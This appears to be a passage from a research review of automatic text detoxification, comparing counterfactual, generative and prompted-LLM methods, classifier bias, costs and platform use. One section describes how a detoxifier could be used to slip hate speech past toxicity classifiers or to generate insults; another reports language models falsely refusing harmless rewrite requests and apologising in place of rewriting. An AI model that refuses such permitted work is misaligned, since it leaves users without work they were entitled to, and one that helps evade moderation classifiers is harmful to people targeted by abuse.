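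Words for social groups cause a similar problem. According to a TensorFlow tutorial, users found after Perspective's launch that it tended to give higher toxicity scores to texts mentioning race or sexual orientation. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that removing such a reference lowered Perspective's score by 0.17 on average, and swapping it for another lowered the score by 0.08. With a cut-off of 0.5, a drop of 0.17 would take a text from 0.60 to 0.43 and change its label.

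A search steered by such a classifier could remove a group's name and leave the hostility in place. It could also keep editing a harmless sentence because the sentence mentions gay people. The paper cautions that the average change isn't necessarily meaningful to someone using the service, and some of the drop may be justified, since removing the target of an attack can make it milder.

Generative methods that use a classifier have the same weakness. ParaGeDi's last step picks the least toxic of ten candidates, and Tatoxa ranks 180 candidates. If a classifier mislabeled 1% of toxic candidates as non-toxic and its mistakes were independent, it would pass at least one of 180 toxic candidates 84% of the time. A model trained with a classifier's score as its reward can learn the classifier's mistakes and repeat them in every rewrite.

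Steering token by token has the same problem. Madhavan and Wadhawan (2024), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, point out that accidental links between words and an attribute such as toxicity can make a model detect the attribute where it is absent. A paraphraser steered by such a model may then avoid harmless words. A language model prompted without a classifier isn't steered by a classifier's errors, though it has its own biases.

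### Disguising hate speech and writing insults

Someone who wants to post hate speech could exploit these errors. Bhan and colleagues warn that a dishonest user could use a detoxifier to search for the smallest change that gets a text past a classifier. With KernelSHAP, the detoxifier needs only the classifier's scores. The user could generate several accepted versions and post the one that readers would find most offensive.

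If a platform offers a detoxifier to the public, users can submit many sentences and see which words change. This shows them what the classifier reacts to, and so something about the platform's rules. Bhan and colleagues expect that some users would then switch to neutral-looking terms, which the classifier would have to learn.

The program could also work in reverse. With "toxic" as the target label, the same search could turn "That idea is flawed" into "That idea is dumb". It would look for a toxic version that is otherwise close to the original, which someone could use to misquote the writer. This is a realistic concern because the method Supranes and colleagues used to create abusive training data would work equally well for harassment.

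### Defences and their limits

To keep people from using the method in reverse to make text more toxic, Bhan and colleagues suggest training the gap-filling model further on detoxified text or blocking it from using words on a list of toxic terms. They admit that neither is a complete guarantee. Both could work on a website that controls the program, but someone running their own copy can restore the ordinary model and delete the list.

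One proposed defense against disguised text is a detector that compares a text's embedding with those of the classifier's training texts and flags any that are unusual. This should catch garbled sentences, but it may work less well against CF-Detox, whose single-word edits mostly put ordinary words in ordinary places. It could also raise false alarms when undisguised texts come from a different website than the training data, as the texts in CF-Detox's own test did.

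Another suggestion is to train the classifier on counterfactual examples so that it stops relying on irrelevant words. TensorFlow's tutorial uses a related technique called counterfactual logit pairing. It takes a text $x$ and a version $x'$ with a different identity term, and adds a penalty if the classifier scores them differently:

$$\mathrm{loss} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\big|g(x)-g(x')\big| .$$

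Here $y$ is the correct label, $g$ is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The same idea could be applied to pairs that differ only in "you" and "they". This approach is more promising than detection because it addresses the cause of the problem, but it works only for weaknesses the developers already know about.

Bhan and colleagues also want platforms to publish their definitions of toxicity and their classifiers' training data, so that users can see and challenge the rules. That is reasonable, but it makes evasion easier, since anyone with the data can train a similar classifier and search for its mistakes in private. Regular retraining would help somewhat, because toxic text reworded to get past the old classifier might not get past the new one.

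Their last safeguard is human review. They advise deleting the most toxic texts and giving moderators softened versions of the less extreme ones. This would spare moderators some distress, but a moderator who sees only the softened version can't tell whether it misrepresents the original.

Human labels can also correct reported scores. Yue's method has people label a random sample and uses their answers to correct a classifier's results for the whole collection. Yue designed it to study patterns in conversations, but a simple version would work for rewrites. Suppose a judge accepts 83% of 662 rewrites, and people check a random 100 and find that the judge's rate on those is 6 points too high. The corrected estimate is 77%, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. This keeps the classifier's bias out of the reported average but doesn't repair any of the rewrites.

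### When the meaning of "toxic" changes

A classifier can also go wrong because the people who labelled its training data defined toxicity differently. Toxic-bert was trained on labels from raters who considered whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion, while Bhan and colleagues' annotators looked for "violent, aggressive or offensive language". A condescending remark might count as toxic under the first definition but not the second, so toxic-bert and the annotators could have ranked some rewrites differently without either being wrong. For a task that concerns one kind of toxicity, such as racism or sexism, Bhan and colleagues suggest training the steering classifier further on examples of that kind.

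Context has a large effect too. The crowd raters in Yue's main dataset saw each comment alone. Other raters labelled 9,903 of the replies after reading the comment that each reply answered. They called 1.2% of these replies toxic, while the original raters called 7.2% toxic. The two groups may have differed in other ways, which could explain part of the gap. A detoxifier trained on labels from raters who saw each comment alone may rewrite many replies that the people in the conversation would find acceptable.

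Showing a language model the earlier comment had a different effect. Yue found that this context strengthened Haiku's tendency to flag deeper replies more often.

Raters' politics and identities matter as well. Bhan and colleagues cite 2022 work by Sap and others, who found that conservative annotators tended to rate African American English as more toxic and anti-Black comments as less harmful. A search steered by a classifier trained on such labels might rewrite dialect into standard English while leaving racist remarks unchanged. To reduce this risk, Bhan and colleagues recommend choosing annotators with diverse values, but if labels are decided by majority vote, the group that a comment insults can still be outvoted.

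Moving to another language adds problems. The multilingual classifier in the Detoxify library covers seven languages, and the last stage of its training uses translations of the English Wikipedia comments. These translations are unlikely to include all the insults that native speakers use. A steering classifier as lenient as the TextDetox judge was in Amharic would label many toxic sentences non-toxic at the start, so the search would not rewrite them.

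Slang also changes, so a classifier trained on a 2018 dataset won't have learned insults and coded terms invented since. Bhan and colleagues recommend frequent updates, but updating a classifier makes its new scores hard to compare with old ones. Even an unchanged language model can be slightly inconsistent. When Yue had Haiku label the same sample again in a later batch, 2.4% of its labels changed.

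MaRCo's developers and Park and colleagues used Perspective as a judge, but it will close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February and offers no direct support for moving to a replacement. Once Perspective closes, researchers who want to add a new method to the MaRCo comparison will have to rescore all the old rewrites with a different judge. Yue already uses Detoxify in place of Perspective.

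## How much control does each approach give over the rewrite?

A counterfactual method gives more control than a prompted language model over where a sentence changes and by how much. Prompting makes it easier to recast a whole sentence or change the definition of toxicity, but harder to predict how closely the model will follow the instructions. Neither approach reliably detects when removing the toxicity would also remove the point of the text.

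The table compares the controls that CF-Detox, ParaGeDi and a prompted language model offer.

| Control | CF-Detox | ParaGeDi | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text changes | Only at the tokens it replaces | Anywhere | Anywhere, though a prompt can mark words |
| How much it changes | Number of rounds, margin, similarity weight | Steering weight, indirectly | Instructions and examples |
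| What counts as toxic | Another classifier | Another steering model | Another written definition |
| What a reader can inspect | A list of replaced tokens | Two sentences side by side | Two sentences, plus an explanation on request |
| Whether it can decline | Yes, if no candidate passes | No | Yes, but often for a poor reason |

### Limiting the number of changes

CF-Detox changes one token per round, so a developer can cap the number of edits by limiting the rounds. With a limit of two rounds, at most two tokens will differ from the original. The developer could also protect names or technical terms by never masking them. Bhan and colleagues describe neither restriction, but both would be simple to add. Most of their rewrites need few edits anyway, with 95% of the first-pass rewrites on DynaHate changing five tokens or fewer.

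The margin and the similarity weight work less directly. Neither sets a maximum, so a sentence with several insults may still need many replacements.

*TIGTEC* loosened both settings for a harder task, turning comedy synopses into horror synopses. It lowered the margin from 0.15 to 0.05 and the similarity weight from 0.3 to 0.15. Even so, the search succeeded on 88.4% of the 474 synopses and changed 8.8% of their words, compared with 98.2% and 4.2% for the film reviews. Cues to a film's genre are usually spread across its synopsis, so replacing one or two words is less likely to change the label.

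ParaGeDi's steering weight doesn't limit the number of changes, because the paraphraser also rewords harmless phrases. A developer who wants a limit has to measure how much each finished rewrite changed the text and reject those over the limit, as AMEND does with its hard thresholds.

### When the whole sentence needs recasting

Replacing one token at a time works poorly when the hostility is in the structure of a sentence. For example, a good rewrite of "Only an idiot would think that idea could work" is "I don't think that idea could work", which is two words shorter and has a different subject. CF-Detox can't delete words, so it can't produce this rewrite.

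The search could replace "idiot" with "optimist", which happens to keep the criticism, or with "expert", which would imply that experts support the idea. Either version would probably pass a toxicity classifier after that one edit, and the search would stop there.

Recasting a sentence at the same length would also be difficult, because the search would have to go through several half-finished versions, most of them ungrammatical, and each would have to score well enough to stay near the front of the queue. The masked language model makes this harder because it chooses words that fit the current sentence, including the parts that still need to change. A generative method avoids the problem by writing the new sentence from the beginning.

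### Asking a language model to change little

Language models respond to an instruction to make small edits, but they don't follow it consistently. GPT-3.5 kept more of the content when its prompt included examples, but it also left in more insults. AMEND's minimal editor likewise kept more of the original wording than its paraphraser did, including more of the toxic words.

People who build detoxification datasets have found that they need to check a language model's rewrites by hand. For the Hebrew part of TextDetox 2025, the prompt contained strict instructions to preserve meaning and tone, two worked examples, and examples of mistakes such as giving unsolicited advice. Dementieva and colleagues report that annotators then reviewed the model's drafts, with instructions to watch for over-softening, missing content, new information, imprecise synonyms and leftover toxic words. The team that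 built the French data also tried language-model drafts, but found biases in them and had a person write all 600 rewrites.

Asking a model to make a comment more constructive gives it even more freedom. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) found 12 cases (12.7%) in which the model changed the writer's opinion, especially when the writer's view lay somewhere along a spectrum. This task was broader than detoxification, so a prompt that asks the model only to remove insults might change opinions less often.

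### Changing what counts as toxic

To change what CF-Detox treats as toxic, users would change the classifier that steers it. Bhan and colleagues suggest this but don't test it. A classifier that detects only racism should label "That idea is dumb" acceptable, so CF-Detox would leave it unchanged.

The narrower classifier would also accept other kinds of abuse in the rewrite. If the program replaced a racial slur with "idiot", the classifier might accept the result because the sentence is no longer racist. The developer would need a second classifier for general insults, or a list of words that the gap-filling model is not allowed to use.

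For ParaGeDi, the developer would have to retrain the GPT-2 model on comments labelled for racism, but could keep the same paraphraser. For a prompted model, the developer only has to write a new definition, which is much easier, but it is hard to know whether the model will apply it.

Yue's tests of Claude Haiku show that an instruction can backfire. Haiku exaggerates how much the toxicity of replies increases deeper in a conversation, and removing "you" from the comments eliminates 67% of this distortion. Yet telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the distortion by about a fifth, and letting the model reason at length before answering increased it by about two-thirds. Yue tested labels rather than rewrites, but a prompted detoxifier also has to decide which words are toxic.

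Raising the cut-off doesn't solve the problem either. When Yue used Haiku to rate comments on four levels and counted only "very toxic" ratings as toxic, it flagged 0.9% of comments and found 6.1% of the toxic ones. A detoxifier that used this cut-off would leave nearly all the toxic comments unchanged.

### Checking what changed

A counterfactual rewrite is easy to compare with the original because the program can list every replacement. It can also show how much each one contributed to the change in the classifier's score. Users seem to want this kind of comparison. *DeMod* (2024) describes a tool that detects toxic wording and suggests changes, and a few users asked to see the original text so they could quickly find the changes.

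But seeing an edit doesn't prove that it preserved the meaning, as the change from "dumb" to "great" shows. Bhan and colleagues describe even their own two-word edit, involving "hell" and "they", as "certainly detoxified, but not perfectly content preserving". The classifier's scores don't measure this loss, so a person has to read both sentences.

A generative method may make too many edits for a list to be useful, but a written explanation can help instead. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, trained their system, DetoxLLM, to explain why a text is toxic before rewriting it. Two people rated explanations for 100 texts on a four-grade scale, giving the top grade to 86% for relevance, 69% for completeness and 70% for persuasiveness. These explanations might convince a user that a comment needs changing, but they describe the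 original, so the user still has to check what the rewrite left out.

### Computing cost

A counterfactual search uses small models but runs them many times. A rough rule is that a language model needs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes:

$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

In one round, CF-Detox's classifier scores 200 candidates. If each has 20 tokens and the classifier is a standard BERT with 110 million parameters, that takes about 880 billion operations. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes about 840 billion operations to process a 20-token instruction and a 20-token sentence, then generate 20 tokens. The two methods use almost the same amount of compute, although the language model is more than 60 times as large as the classifier.

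How the two approaches compare in computation depends on the settings. Extra rounds and KernelSHAP add computation to the search, as does the embedding model, which the estimate leaves out. Adding ten example pairs of 40 tokens each to the prompt would increase the language model's computation more than sevenfold, unless the program stores its calculations for the unchanging part of the prompt. The number of operations also doesn't measure time, because a program can score many candidates at once, while a language model has to write its tokens in order.

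Among related search methods, MiCE takes about 15 seconds per film review and CLOSS takes 540 classifier runs, but neither figure was measured on toxic text. Generative systems that rank many candidates, such as Tatoxa, also need a lot of computation.

Speed may limit which models a platform can use for live chat. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) explains that "extremely large models don't work in real time" for filtering messages on its gaming platform, so smaller specialised models check the messages first and send only the uncertain cases to very large models. A detoxifier could do the same, using a small editor for simple swearing and a larger model for sentences that need restructuring.

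### Texts that people can't detoxify

The share of texts that contain little besides contempt depends on the source and on the definition of toxicity. Annotators could detoxify 1,007 of the 2,328 Hindi posts and 1,000 of the 2,995 Amharic tweets that Dementieva and colleagues collected for their multilingual dataset.

The yield was even lower for the Japanese part of TextDetox 2025. Dementieva and colleagues report that an annotator went through 3,488 sentences from an anonymous forum and rewrote 600, or 17%. The annotator left out most of the others because the whole text was toxic, and some because they weren't toxic at all.

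Before giving any French sentences to the human annotator, the team asked Llama 3.1 70B whether each one could be detoxified. The model rejected about half of the Reddit sentences with a Perspective score of 75 or more out of 100, but only 22% of those with scores from 50 to 75. This suggests that more toxic sentences are harder to rewrite, but these are a language model's judgements, and people might have been able to rewrite some of the sentences it rejected.

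CF-Detox doesn't test whether a sentence can be detoxified while keeping its meaning. It returns nothing if no candidate satisfies the classifier, but a candidate can satisfy the classifier because it has dropped the original message. A failed search is also weak evidence that a sentence can't be detoxified, since the best rewrite might have needed a deletion.

### How DetoxLLM flags them

DetoxLLM adds a separate check on meaning. Khondaker and colleagues kept training texts that can't be detoxified without losing their message, so the system learned to write something non-toxic even in those cases. A BERT classifier then compares the original with the rewrite. If it classifies their meanings as different, the user gets the rewrite with a warning.

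ChatGPT supplied the labels for training this classifier. To test it, Khondaker and colleagues used human rewrites from ParaDetox as examples of preserved meaning. As examples of meaning that was not preserved, they paired sentences that human annotators had judged impossible to detoxify with DetoxLLM's rewrites of them. The classifier was right 82.7% of the time. The best existing paraphrase detector they tried, another BERT model, reached 79.3%, so training a detector specifically for detoxification helped only a little.

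The test may also have been easier than real use. People wrote all the rewrites in one class and DetoxLLM wrote all the rewrites in the other, so the classifier could have told them apart by style as well as meaning. A fairer test would include successful and unsuccessful rewrites by the same system.

The usefulness of the warnings also depends on how many texts can't be detoxified. Suppose the detector is right 83% of the time for both kinds of text, and that 200 of 1,000 texts can't be detoxified. It would correctly warn about 166 of those 200 but also give 136 false warnings, so nearly half of all warnings would be wrong. If 800 of the texts couldn't be detoxified, as on a forum like the Japanese one, there would be 664 correct warnings and only 34 false ones.

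Human raters graded the full DetoxLLM system higher than an earlier one, a BART model trained on ParaDetox. Four people, working in pairs, rated rewrites of 200 texts. Where detoxification was possible, they gave one of the top two grades to 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites and 40.6% of the BART model's. Where it wasn't, Khondaker and colleagues report 55% less toxic output from DetoxLLM. This last figure covers only toxicity, since the raters had already accepted that the meaning would be lost.

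### Language models that refuse

Whether a language model refuses to rewrite a text depends on more than whether the text can be detoxified. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to detoxify hateful and offensive texts while preserving their meaning. The models refused between 3% and 32% of requests, depending on the model and the dataset, counting rewrites with unnecessary moral advice as refusals.

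Mixtral, one of the nine, refused 3.7% of the texts from ParaDetox but 32.5% of those from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset that mentions social groups much more often. To see which topics were overrepresented among the refusals, Im and colleagues divided each topic's share of the refusals by its share of the original texts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. Swearing seems to matter less, as only about a fifth of the refused HateXplain texts contained a swearword.

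Im and colleagues count every refusal as a false refusal because a request to detoxify a text is harmless. But the refused texts tended to be more toxic, and some may have been impossible to rewrite. This is less likely for texts from ParaDetox, which mostly consists of sentences that people managed to rewrite. The nine models are also older or smaller than today's strongest models, which may behave differently.

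Refusals can make a system look better than it is. In Khondaker and colleagues' tests, a classifier rated 98% of Llama 2 Chat's answers non-toxic, but their average similarity to the originals was only 0.20, because the model often produced an apology instead of a rewrite. A platform that relied on such a model would need to detect refusals and send those texts to a person.

### Delete, suggest or replace

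Bhan and colleagues want moderators to stay in charge because a fully automatic detoxifier could let harmful content spread. They propose deleting the most toxic texts, because rewriting them would probably change their meaning completely, and suggesting rewrites only for moderately toxic ones.

The French figures suggest that a toxicity score alone is a crude way to choose which texts to delete. The team started with 12,601 toxic sentences from Reddit, and the language model accepted 9,103 as suitable for rewriting. Combined with the two rejection rates, these counts imply that roughly 2,600 sentences scored 75 or more. Deleting all of these would discard about 1,300 that the model accepted, while about 2,200 unsuitable sentences would remain in the middle range. A separate check on whether a text can be detoxified would therefore be useful at both toxicity levels.

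Another option is to let the author decide before posting. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, had been showing people a reminder when they were about to post a potentially unkind comment. In 2023 it began testing AI-written revisions in these reminders. Nextdoor (2024) reports that 26% of users who saw a suggested revision adopted it. Across the old and new reminders, 36% edited or withheld their comment, and seeing the reminders reduced rule-breaking content by 15%.

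These figures are Nextdoor's own, and they don't separate the effect of the suggested wording from that of being asked to reconsider. A reminder may work without any rewrite. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico tested this kind of reminder in a randomised experiment on Twitter, which prompted users to reconsider before posting something offensive. Nextdoor also treats the low rate of feedback on the AI reminder, only 0.16% of users, as a sign of high satisfaction, but most people who dislike a feature probably don't report it.

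In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) describe a randomised experiment that paired 1,574 people to discuss gun regulation with someone who disagreed with them. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three ways to rephrase certain messages. That person could choose one, edit it or send the original. The suggestions improved the reported quality of the conversation and respect for opponents, particularly for the partner who did not receive them, without systematically changing views on gun policy.

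Argyle and colleagues report that participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, or about two-thirds. But they also say that suggestions replaced 899 messages, exactly half of 1,798, so the acceptance rate is uncertain. The messages weren't selected for toxicity, and the assistant could add politeness or acknowledge the other person's view, so people might react differently to a program that removes their insults. In *Nudging Civility on Online Social Networks with Large Language Models*, t'Serstevens, Oschatz and colleagues (2026) study uncivil language more directly, using simulated online debates, as well as the effects on people who only read the debates.

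Writers who can edit a suggestion sometimes restore part of their original tone. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, participants accepted 62% of suggestions. When they edited the text, they mostly removed excess cheerfulness rather than civility, since its average sentiment score fell from 0.78 to 0.21 while its toxicity score rose only from 0.08 to 0.11.

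Roblox gives the author less choice. Since March 2026, it has automatically rephrased profanity in chats between age-checked users, so that "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!". Everyone in the chat gets a notice that the message was rephrased, and the sender can see which words weren't allowed. The original still counts as a violation, so someone who keeps swearing faces the same penalties as before. Roblox reports that earlier warnings and time-outs reduced filtered messages by 5%, but it gives no results for the rephrasing. Starting with profanity is sensible because a swearword often adds little to the message, and the program can remove it without guessing what the sender meant.
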